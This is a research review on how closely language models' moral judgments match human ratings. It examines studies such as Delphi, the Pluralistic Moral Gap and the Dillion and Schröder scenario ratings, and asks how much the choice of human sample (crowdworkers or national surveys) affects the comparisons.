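The raters also often disagreed about reasons. On commonsense items, where they could choose several moral principles, two raters shared on average 42% of the principles that either had chosen, while a rater and a model shared 35%. For deontology, the figures were 26.5% and 23.5%. On these measures, models' reasons differ from people's only slightly more than people's differ from each other. The top models' reasons overlapped far more with each other, by 69% for commonsense and 48% for deontology. Machidon and colleagues note that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

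### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

An earlier project used ETHICS labels as training data. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Delphi, a system for predicting people's judgments of everyday situations. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments from five existing datasets, including the short commonsense items in ETHICS. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

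The 92.8% score measures Delphi's agreement with more labels from the same sources as its training data. Delphi learned from the crowdworkers' answers, so if they differ from the population, Delphi's answers and the answer key probably both differ in the same way. The score does not reflect such a difference, and Delphi could score lower against labels from a national sample.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticized the project partly on these grounds. The Delphi paper described its data as diverse and said that the judgments came from people "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Three workers judged each of Delphi's free-text answers, and the majority decided, but the paper gave no demographics for these workers. In the source datasets that did describe their raters, the raters were overwhelmingly white and in the United States. *Does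 Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that little is known about the raters for two of the sources, ETHICS and Scruples, except that they worked on MTurk. Talat and colleagues also argued that averaging people's judgments is no substitute for ethical debate, and that a system that tells users what is wrong is prescribing, whatever its designers intend.

In a later revision, Jiang and colleagues replied that they do not endorse particular judgments and that the Norm Bank represents the values of its crowdworkers. They added the raters' demographics where the source papers had reported them. They also accepted that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments can pick up their shared prejudices, and suggested combining such data with general principles of justice. These changes narrow the claim, but the 92.8% score still doesn't measure agreement with Americans in general.

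Their best argument about the sample is that other research has found philosophical intuitions to be surprisingly stable across demographic groups. If everyday moral judgments are similarly stable, most lopsided labels would stay the same with a different sample. The argument gives less support to close labels, because a small difference between groups, such as 53% versus 47%, can reverse the majority.

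### Shares of "acceptable" votes

Comparing shares avoids this jump at 50% and keeps the disagreement that ETHICS throws away. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then calculated:

gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers "acceptable"|

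The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 25 points. Claude models averaged 28, and a panel combining several models had the smallest average gap, at 22. Gaps were small on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gaps rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving one answer, usually "acceptable".

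If the dilemmas were spread evenly from a 50–50 split to unanimity, a program that always gave the majority's answer would have an average gap of 25 points, and so would one that tossed a coin. The best single models therefore did about as well as either, though for advice it matters which of the two a model resembles. The gap also grows with disagreement partly because of arithmetic, since any model that always gives the majority's answer will be further from people when the majority is 55% than when it is 95%.

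Random error also adds to the gap. Two groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 percentage points on average, so even a perfect model would have an average gap above zero.

These gaps are differences between levels, so they depend directly on which people are sampled. If a model answers "acceptable" 90% of the time and the forum's users do so 60% of the time, the gap is 30 points. With a national sample, the gap would be 20 points if people answered "acceptable" 70% of the time and 40 points if they did so 50% of the time. Shifts of this size are possible because the human judgments come from people who chose to comment on a Reddit forum, but nobody has measured such shifts for these dilemmas.

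The models also read different texts from the commenters, who had judged the original posts. To stop models from recognizing the posts, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. If a rewrite left out a telling detail, the models' judgments could differ from the commenters' even if their moral views were the same.

Models told to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender did slightly worse than the plain OpenAI models. Prompting a model with values that commenters often mention on the topic improved alignment by 64.3%. But this fits the model to the forum, and it would bring the model closer to the public only where the forum's members and the public agree.

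The values in the explanations showed a difference like the one Machidon and colleagues found. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. Some of this difference is expected, since asking one model 32 times is likely to produce less variety than asking 32 people.

### Single answers against published percentages

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and compared their answers with published human choices. The human data came from earlier studies of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals, most of them Muslim, who read the dilemmas in Persian or in a second language. For the models, the study counted one answer per question, which the tables report as 100%.

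People reading in three languages gave yes-or-no answers to four of the dilemmas. These were about pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a resume, and meeting a judge socially to help win a case. Both models answered "no" to all four.

| Share of people answering "no" | Footbridge | Wallet | Resume | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian (257 people) | 63% | 86% | 77% | 65% |
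| English (142 people) | 65% | 83% | 80% | 52% |
| Arabic (211 people) | 50% | 86% | 76% | 74% |

On the footbridge question, the Arabic readers split 105 "no" to 106 "yes", so the models match the majority of Persian and English readers but miss the Arabic majority by a single vote. The share of votes shifts by about 13 points from Persian to Arabic, just enough to cross 50%. This shift may come from the language or from differences between the groups. On the wallet question, the majority label would stay the same even if the shift were more than twice as large.

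Models can also match the majority label but differ widely from the human vote share. In one dilemma about COVID-19, participants decided whether to transfer their own son to another hospital, knowing that he would infect nurses who could die. Both models opposed the transfer, as did most people, but 47% of people would have gone ahead, so the models differed from the human share by 47 points.

With three options, a label can change even more easily. When people could push the man, flip a switch or do nothing, 39.2% did nothing and 34% flipped the switch. Both models chose to flip the switch, so they would have matched the most common human answer if 2.7% of the sample had flipped it instead of doing nothing.

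Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply utilitarian, because their answers change with the scenario. That conclusion depends little on the human sample, but one answer per question is weak evidence for it. In their comparisons, ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 agreed on only 82.4% of the moral choices, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 agreed on 70.6%.

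## Comparisons of mean moral ratings

A mean rating measures how wrong people think an act is, not just whether most of them think it is wrong, so even a slightly stricter or more lenient sample changes it. But the best-known result about mean ratings is a correlation across scenarios, which would stay the same if every scenario's rating rose or fell by the same amount. Testing whether a model matches people's levels therefore requires comparing the means themselves.

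### The correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 16 example scenarios, then had it rate 464 others from five psychology papers. These ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human means. In the one dataset the researchers broke down by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, for example, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

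Dillion and colleagues name the five papers but don't say how each recruited its raters, so it is unclear from their article how many of the raters worked on MTurk. One of the five, by Clifford and colleagues (2015), introduced a set of short stories about moral violations. Kirgis (2025) used the same stories in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* and describes the human raters as respondents on Qualtrics, a survey company. If that is right, at least one of the pooled datasets did not come from MTurk.

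The pooled means have another problem as a test of levels. According to *gpt as participant*, the project's web page, the researchers averaged the original scores and converted them to a scale from −4 to 4. But the scale Kirgis used for the Clifford stories runs from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", with no positive half. If the original raters used a similar scale, the researchers had to decide whether "not at all wrong" should become a neutral 0 or a very moral 4. Within one dataset, that choice doesn't affect the correlation if the conversion is linear, but it does affect the gap between the model's mean and people's.

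### High correlations with extreme ratings

In *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, Grizzard and colleagues (2025) criticized the reliance on correlation. They found a near-perfect correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and people's, but the mean ratings differed on most scenarios. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the study as evidence that models give more extreme ratings than people do.

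The ratings published with *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Schröder and colleagues, show the same pattern. They adapted 30 of the 2023 scenarios and recruited Americans on Prolific, 374 of whom passed an attention check. People and models rated how ethical each act was on a scale from −4 to 4. On the original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99.

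GPT-4o-mini's mean was more extreme than the human mean on 29 of the 30 scenarios. For breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information, people averaged −2.30 and the model −3.94. For campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, people averaged 2.60 and the model 3.86. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.9 points. If about half the participants rated each version of a scenario, 27 of the 30 gaps are more than twice their standard error.

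A national sample that was stricter about every act wouldn't remove these gaps, because it would be closer to the model on the bad acts but further from it on the good ones. To match the model, a sample would have to rate the bad acts lower and the good acts higher. More attentive respondents could shift the means this way, since random answers pull every mean toward the middle of the scale. But if 8% of the answers were random and averaged zero, they would move a true mean of −3.00 only to −2.76.

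### How far ratings move when the meaning changes

Schröder and colleagues used the 30 scenarios mainly to test a contrast. They changed the meaning of each one by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. Each participant rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | *Rightfully* convicted | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
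| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 to 1.22 | −3.80 to −3.90 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its *owner* | Its *key* | 3.36 to −0.47 | 3.64 to 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* | *Rats* | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly *neighbor* | An elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |

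Across all 30 pairs, the human mean changed by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned on psychology experiments, changed by 1.25, only slightly closer to the human figure than ordinary Llama. The correlation between models and people fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

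This is a difference in the size of the changes. Their direction is less informative, because every human rating moved toward the opposite end of the scale, and a model rating that starts at −3.9 has almost no room to move any other way. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 pairs, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a point.

The ratings for trapping cats and rats also show why absolute levels alone can mislead. Schröder and colleagues correctly note that models considered both kinds of trap unethical, while people approved of trapping rats. But GPT-4o-mini still rated trapping rats 2.4 points higher than trapping cats, more than half the human difference of 4.0 points.

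A different human sample is unlikely to explain the overall result. The average human change would have to shrink by 43% to match Centaur's and by 81% to match GPT-4o-mini's, and people in a national sample would presumably still care whether prisoners were guilty.

### The dispute over confusing scenarios

Some of the rewordings make little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone offers to help an elderly neighbor paint his dog. Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that people can't give stable moral ratings to such scenarios, so a model's failure to match those ratings is weak evidence about the model.

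People rated the reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals (an average of 2.70, compared with 1.45) and disagreed more about how moral the acts in them were. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points. Adjusting for people's disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

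The reply weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it. The 95% interval for the final difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the full original gap. Thirty pairs are too few to tell how much of the gap is due to confusion. Dillion and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement can reflect a hard moral question, not only a bad sentence, in which case adjusting for disagreement removes some of the difficulty the test should measure.

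GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved in the cases about releasing guilty prisoners and winning a marathon by running the course. Neither scenario is odd, so confusion does not explain these failures, which are the clearest. Confusion may, however, have inflated the human average of 2.20. The human rating for helping the neighbor fell from 3.22 to 0.24 when his house became his dog. People may have chosen an answer near the middle because they didn't know what painting a dog involved. If so, the drop of about 3 points would count toward the human change without reflecting a moral judgment.

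Human raters agreed with each other less in Schröder and colleagues' data than in Dillion and colleagues'. In the former, the standard deviation of people's ratings averages 1.58 for the original scenarios and 2.23 for the reworded ones. Dillion and colleagues report 1.30 and 1.66 for the same two sets, apparently from new raters. The two groups may have been different kinds of people, but the instructions could also matter, because Schröder and colleagues warned participants that some behaviors would seem bizarre and asked them to rate those behaviors anyway.

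### New raters for 72 old scenarios

The main part of the 2026 study nearly replaces one human sample with another. Dillion and colleagues took 72 scenarios from the 2023 set and wrote a new version of each, changing the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention. They recruited 727 Americans through Connect, an online platform, to rate the scenarios from −4 to 4. The sample matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and age. It is a quota sample in the terms used here, though the paper calls it nationally representative.

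Four models rated the same 144 scenarios. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is measured in points on the rating scale.

| Model | Correlation, original scenarios | Correlation, new scenarios | Mean squared error, all | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.75 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 points |
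| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 1.17 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.92 | 1.39 points |

Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Qwen had a lower correlation than GPT-5 but a smaller error, meaning its ratings were closer to people's.

The strong correlation in the 2023 study doesn't seem to depend on its particular raters. A version of GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.95 with the pooled human data, at 0.97 with Schröder and colleagues' Prolific users on 30 of the original scenarios, and at 0.97 with the Connect users on 72. If one set of model ratings correlates at *a* with one group's means and at *b* with another group's means for the same scenarios, the two groups' means must correlate with each other by at least:

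minimum correlation = ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If two groups' mean ratings correlate with the same model's ratings at 0.95 and 0.97, they must correlate with each other at about 0.85 or higher, so the groups cannot rank the scenarios very differently.

That calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies used different models, prompts and sets of scenarios. The 2023 study used text-davinci-003 and showed it example scenarios before asking for ratings. The 2026 study used a later GPT-3.5 Turbo model, gave it no examples, and covered only 72 of the 464 scenarios. Examples can teach a model how people use the scale, so removing them could raise or lower the model's ratings even if people's ratings stayed the same.

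A direct comparison of the old and new human means would avoid this problem. The 2023 project page has the old data, but the 2026 paper doesn't list the new mean for each scenario or report how far the two sets of human means differ. The paper therefore supports the claim that the ranking of scenarios is stable, but not that the mean ratings themselves are.

### What the split-half comparison measures

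As a benchmark for the models' errors, Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human ratings at random into two halves and compared the halves' mean rating for each scenario. The means differed by 0.23 points on average. Since even two halves of the same sample differ, the researchers warn against treating every statistically significant error as meaningful misalignment.

The warning is fair, but random error in the human means can't account for most of Qwen's or GPT-3.5's error. A mean from the full sample has about half the random error of the difference between two halves. This puts the mean's random error at roughly 0.14 points, in the same units as the table's typical errors. Qwen's typical error is about five times as large, and GPT-3.5's is nearly ten times as large.

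The split-half figure of 0.23 points also doesn't measure how far Connect users' ratings differ from those of a national probability sample. Both halves come from the same platform and have the same quotas, so anything unusual about Connect users affects both equally. The difference from a national sample could be much larger than 0.23 points or close to zero.

A model's mean rating can match people's even when its individual ratings don't, because ratings that are too harsh on bad acts and too generous on good ones cancel in the average. GPT-5's ratings of the original scenarios were on average neither higher nor lower than people's (interval −0.22 to 0.23 points), but its typical error on those scenarios was 0.95 points. In Schröder and colleagues' data, such errors cancel in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which differ from people's by an average of 0.9 points in either direction but have a mean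 only 0.15 points lower.

The 72 pairs would also allow a contrast test, but Dillion and colleagues compared the size of the models' errors on the old and new versions, not how far the ratings moved between them. They found no significant difference. However, a model that rates the original 0.8 points too high and the new version 0.8 points too low makes equally large errors on both but gets the contrast wrong by 1.6 points. Comparing the changes for each pair, as Schröder and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

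### Asking a model for its own rating or for people's

A comparison of levels also depends on what the researchers ask the model to do. In some of the 2026 study's prompts, they asked the model to rate a scenario. In others, they asked it to estimate how a sample of people would rate the scenario, for example by giving the percentage who would choose each point on the scale.

The second task produced a much better match to the spread of human answers. Dillion and colleagues measured the mismatch as the share of answers that would have to move to a different point on the scale to make the two distributions equal. The mismatch averaged 54% when they asked GPT-5 for its own rating 500 times, and was 27% when they asked it once for the percentages. Qwen, however, gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when the researchers asked for an average and a standard deviation.

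These results show that GPT-5 can partly predict how people disagree, which is useful to someone who wants to predict a survey, but they don't show that its own judgments are as varied as people's. The prompt also referred only to "a sample of human participants", without naming a country or a platform. If national and online samples differ, the prompt doesn't specify which one the researcher wants.

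### Utilitarian attitudes in two groups of people

Some studies use questionnaires about general moral principles instead of scenarios. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that people should promote everyone's good equally, even when that requires self-sacrifice. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

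The researchers asked about each statement using six sets of instructions, some of which reversed the scale, and averaged the answers. This reduces the effect of a model's tendency to choose particular numbers or positions. They also dropped 5 of the 30 model averages because the underlying answers were too inconsistent.

The human reference group was 282 people from an earlier study, 63% of them women and 80% with some college education. Marraffini and colleagues also cite a study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries who answered in Spanish. The table compares both groups with some of the models.

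| Group or model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 282 people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| 15,420 Latin Americans | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi-6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

The mean ratings of the two human groups differ by 0.23 points on beneficence and 0.07 on harm. None of the 15 models has a mean between the two human means, so the choice of reference group doesn't change whether a model is above or below people. The finding that models reject instrumental harm looks especially secure, because ten of the 11 usable averages are below both human means, six of them by more than a point.

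Claims that a model closely matches people are less secure. On beneficence, GPT-4 differs from the 282 people by only 0.01 points, but from the Latin Americans by 0.24. Llama 3 70B differs from the 282 people by 0.36 points and from the Latin Americans by 0.13. A researcher looking for the model most like people would therefore choose GPT-4 when comparing with the 282 people, but Llama when comparing with the Latin Americans.

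Marraffini and colleagues describe the similarity of the human means as strong evidence that the results are not specific to one small community. The similarity is good evidence against a large difference between these two groups, who differ in language and country. But even a sample of 15,420 can be unrepresentative, and two groups can resemble each other while both differ from a national population. The researchers also say that the 282 people do not represent humanity.

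The researchers' claim that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence also needs some qualification. Of the 14 usable averages, 11 are above both human means, but those of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are below them, and the larger models were generally closer to people. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tested nine models on 90 new statements and got similar averages, which is evidence that the results don't depend on the original wording. No people rated the new statements, so this test doesn't show how closely the models match people on them.

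### A baseline for moral foundations

Kirgis compared 21 models with a human baseline that he describes as nationally representative. His study uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models rated 116 short stories from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one loyalty story, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

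On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty. Kirgis interprets the pattern as a liberal slant, because earlier research found that liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

The human ratings come from Clifford and colleagues' 2015 paper. Under limitations, Kirgis calls them "one sample of human respondents on Qualtrics" and recommends combining several human samples. Companies like Qualtrics usually recruit people who have opted in to surveys, so the baseline is more likely to be a quota or convenience sample than a probability sample. The ratings are also about ten years older than the newest models he tested.

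If a national sample rated everything more harshly by the same amount, the difference between the gaps for care and loyalty wouldn't change. But politics affects ratings of some foundations more than others. If the 2015 respondents were more liberal than the country, as many online samples are, they probably rated disloyalty and disobedience more leniently than the country would. A national sample would then make the models' slant look larger. If the respondents were more conservative, the slant would look smaller with a national sample.

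Kirgis also found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Whether the larger of two models is further from people depends on the human sample, although the difference between the models' ratings does not. Suppose a company's small model gives disloyalty an average rating of 2.0 and its large model gives it 1.6. With a human mean of 2.2, the large model is further from people. If the human mean were 1.5, it would be closer. This finding therefore requires an accurate estimate of the human mean.

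### Comparisons with national value surveys

Large international surveys have much better human samples. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared models with two of them. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 behaviors are, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. The other, a 2013 Pew survey, covered eight moral topics in 39 countries.

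For most of the models, the researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to a phrase such as "always justifiable" than to "never justifiable" in a sentence about a topic and a country. They then correlated these scores with the national averages. Google's Gemma 9B had a correlation of 0.44 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 with the Pew data, while Llama 2 70B had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60. Mohammadi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which gave numerical ratings directly, did much better than the earlier or smaller models.

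Even with a better human sample, this comparison doesn't test absolute levels. The researchers rescaled each of these models' scores to run from −1 to 1, which removes the model's overall level of approval, though that level wouldn't have affected the correlation anyway. The correlation also combines differences between topics with differences between countries. A model could do fairly well by rating political violence as worse than divorce everywhere, even if its ratings didn't reflect how any two countries differ.

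Data processing may also have distorted the human averages. The World Values Survey scale runs from 1 to 10, but Mohammadi and colleagues recorded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 before averaging. If those zeros went into the averages, a country where 10% of people gave no answer and the rest averaged 5 would score 4.5. Countries where more people gave no answer would look stricter than they are.

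Dillion and colleagues (2026) tested levels more directly. They used 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which requires a probability sample of at least 1,000 adults in each country. They asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries. The main analysis covers the 36 questions with fixed response options.

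GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the national averages at 0.60, and Llama's at 0.50. For the United States, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.61, and the typical error was about 0.5 points for both models. Many questions have five response options, so half a point is a substantial error. GPT-4.1 did worst on Japan, with a correlation of 0.34 and a typical error of about 0.9 points.

These correlations are far below the 0.97 for moral scenarios, probably more because the questions and tasks differ than because of the quality of the human sample. The scenarios range from cruelty to heroism, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The survey questions all concern family life, where average answers differ less and the ranking is harder to predict. The models estimated a country's answers to the survey but gave their own ratings of the scenarios.

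The survey results came out in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. But this was the survey's fifth round on family and gender roles, and the models may have learned from earlier rounds, which would help them wherever national attitudes had changed little.

Dillion and colleagues also tried to simulate national samples. They gave Llama the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 real respondents per country and asked it to answer as each one. Its answers correlated with the real respondents' answers at only 0.28. With all the countries pooled, 37% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 24% when the researchers asked Llama directly for the percentages. Similarly, invented demographic profiles hardly changed the models' ratings in Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing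 study.

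## How much moral effects and moral ratings change between crowdworkers and national samples

The surest way to find out how much a human contrast differs between crowdworkers and a national sample is to run the same experiment on both. Political scientists have done this for more than two dozen experiments, mostly on social and political attitudes. The evidence on moral dilemmas covers many more countries but is less direct, because it comes mainly from students and other volunteers.

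### Experiments run on both kinds of sample

Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, repeated 12 experiments on MTurk in 2015 that had originally used probability samples. Most tried to change people's opinions on subjects such as gun control, immigration or the death penalty. The effect in such an experiment is a contrast, the average answer of people who saw a message minus that of people who didn't.

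The 12 experiments gave 40 pairs of effects. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on MTurk, all in the same direction as in the original. Effect sizes in the two samples correlated at 0.85.

For three of the experiments, Coppock also recruited a fresh national sample. Across the ten effects in these experiments, the MTurk estimates correlated at 0.90 with the original national estimates and at 0.96 with the fresh ones, while the two sets of national estimates correlated at 0.85. Switching to MTurk seems to have changed the results no more than repeating the national survey did, although ten effects are too few to rank the three correlations.

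Other projects found weaker agreement. Coppock reports a correlation of 0.75 for 20 experiments that Mullinix and colleagues repeated in 2015, and only 0.41 for work by Krupnikov and Levine. Krupnikov and Levine compared MTurk with a sample from the polling firm YouGov, using messages that they expected to affect some groups more than others. When effects differ between groups, a contrast should depend on the sample.

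A high correlation doesn't show that effects are equally large in both samples. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared effect sizes in 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 individual responses. They split each sample by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, then compared the two samples' effects within each group. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), about three times as many as expected by chance. In no comparison did both samples show significant effects in opposite directions.

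They also estimated a slope, which is how much the national effect increased for each one-unit increase in the MTurk effect. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between effects were equally large in both samples. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, and 15 of the 16 were below 1. Among conservatives, for example, the slope was 0.75 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.99), so if two messages' effects differed by 0.4 standard deviations on MTurk, they would differ by about 0.3 in the national sample.

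This is weak evidence that contrasts are smaller in national samples than among crowdworkers, because the groups overlap and only the interval for conservatives excludes 1. If moral contrasts followed this pattern, a model with a larger effect than crowdworkers would exceed the public's effect by even more.

### Why the effects carried over

Coppock and colleagues think the results agreed because each message had a similar effect on nearly everyone. Within an experiment, most groups' effects were close to the overall average. In 25 of the 27 pairs, they found no significant difference between the samples in how effects varied across groups.

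However, the tests for such variation are less sensitive than the 2018 article claimed. Coppock's *Errata* corrects the figures for an experiment with 500 people per condition. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the test detects this about 61% of the time rather than 80%, and with a standard deviation of 0.1, 15% of the time rather than 60%. The messages changed opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, so the test would usually miss variation half as large as the average effect.

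Missing that much variation matters less than it might seem. If an effect changes steadily with a trait, then:

change in contrast = (standard deviation of the effect across people) × (correlation between the effect and the trait) × (difference between the samples on the trait, in standard deviations)

Suppose the effect averages 0.2 and varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two samples differ by half a standard deviation in religiosity. Even if religiosity explained all the variation, the average effect would change by 0.05, a quarter of its size. With a more typical correlation of 0.3 between religiosity and the effect, it would change by 0.015. The effect would keep its direction in both cases, but a change of 0.05 might overturn a claim that a model's effect is slightly larger than people's.

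Few, if any, of these experiments involved moral dilemmas, so they are only a partial guide. They usually changed what people read before answering, whereas moral experiments change the act that people judge. Contrasts in moral experiments can also be much larger. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points on a yes–no question that divides people evenly, whereas switch and footbridge differed by 30 points among the Moral Machine's visitors. A larger contrast is harder to reverse, but its size can also vary more between groups.

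Coppock adds that he chose experiments with fairly precise estimates, some of which had passed peer review before anyone collected data. Less careful experiments may not replicate as well in either kind of sample.

### Personal force and intention across 45 countries

No published experiment on personal force, intention, omission or yes–no wording seems to have given the same moral cases to both MTurk workers and a national probability sample. The closest evidence is a survey, cited by Awad and colleagues, that gave trolley cases to large random samples in China, Russia and the United States, but it compares countries rather than crowdworkers and the public.

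There is much more evidence on whether moral contrasts hold across cultures. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, Bago and colleagues found that people in each of 45 countries favored the sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

That study also separated personal force from intention, since the standard switch and footbridge cases differ in both. To isolate force, the researchers compared two footbridge cases in which the man's death is the means of saving the five. In one the agent uses a switch, and in the other the agent pushes the man with a pole. To isolate intention, they compared the footbridge case that uses a switch with the ordinary switch case, which also involves no personal force but in which the death is a side effect.

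A total of 27,502 people completed the survey, about 7,700 in the first experiment and 19,300 in the second. Each person rated how acceptable the action was on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers grouped the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, following earlier work with the Moral Machine data. Personal force and intention each lowered acceptability in all three clusters. Physical contact, which they tested by comparing pushing by hand with pushing with a pole, had no clear effect.

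The interaction between force and intention was less consistent. This interaction exists if force lowers acceptability more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect. The table gives a Bayes factor for it, which is how many times more probable the data are if the interaction exists than if it doesn't. The researchers required a Bayes factor above 10 to conclude that the interaction exists and below 0.1 to conclude that it doesn't.

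| Participants who already knew such dilemmas | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Included | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 2.9 |

The Eastern results are inconclusive and do not show that the interaction is absent there. The Southern result narrowly misses the threshold when familiar participants are excluded, and that cluster had only 690 usable participants, far fewer than planned. When the dilemma involved a speedboat instead of a trolley, the interaction was smaller in every cluster, and the evidence for it was strong only in the Western cluster.

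The 140 participating laboratories recruited from university participant pools or platforms such as MTurk, so these are not national probability samples. Participants were 26 years old on average, and 65% were women. The study therefore supports the claim that the effects of force and intention have the same direction in many cultures, but it can't show how large those effects are among, say, Americans over 60.

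The size of a moral contrast also depends on the story. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, found that judgments were influenced both by personal force and by whether the harm was a means or a side effect, in larger and more diverse samples than an earlier study's. But they cite a meta-analysis in which the effect of means versus side effect was small and depended on whether the case involved force.

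The earlier study, by Railton, included a case in which pushing a man onto a suicide bomber would save the passengers on a bus. Although this case involves a push, participants responded to it more as they did to the switch case than to the footbridge case. McHugh and colleagues identified a confound that probably influenced his results, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a researcher comparing how a model and people respond to force needs to use the same story for both, whatever the sample.

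### Shifts in moral ratings

MTurk workers differ from population-based samples on many demographic and political measures, and Coppock notes that they have more liberal attitudes than the public. These differences can shift the level of moral ratings even when moral effects are similar in both samples.

A similar pattern appears between countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes people's ranking of the three trolley cases as universal in Awad and colleagues' data, but the acceptability of sacrifice was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

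No study seems to have directly measured how much moral effects and ratings change between crowdworkers and national samples. Such a study would give the same trolley cases or wrongness ratings to MTurk workers and a national probability sample, then report the difference before and after weighting. The two pairs of human samples, one for utilitarian attitudes and one for the whistleblowing case, differed by 0.07 to 0.34 points on six- or seven-point scales. Neither pair includes a national probability sample, so these differences don't limit how large the shift could be.

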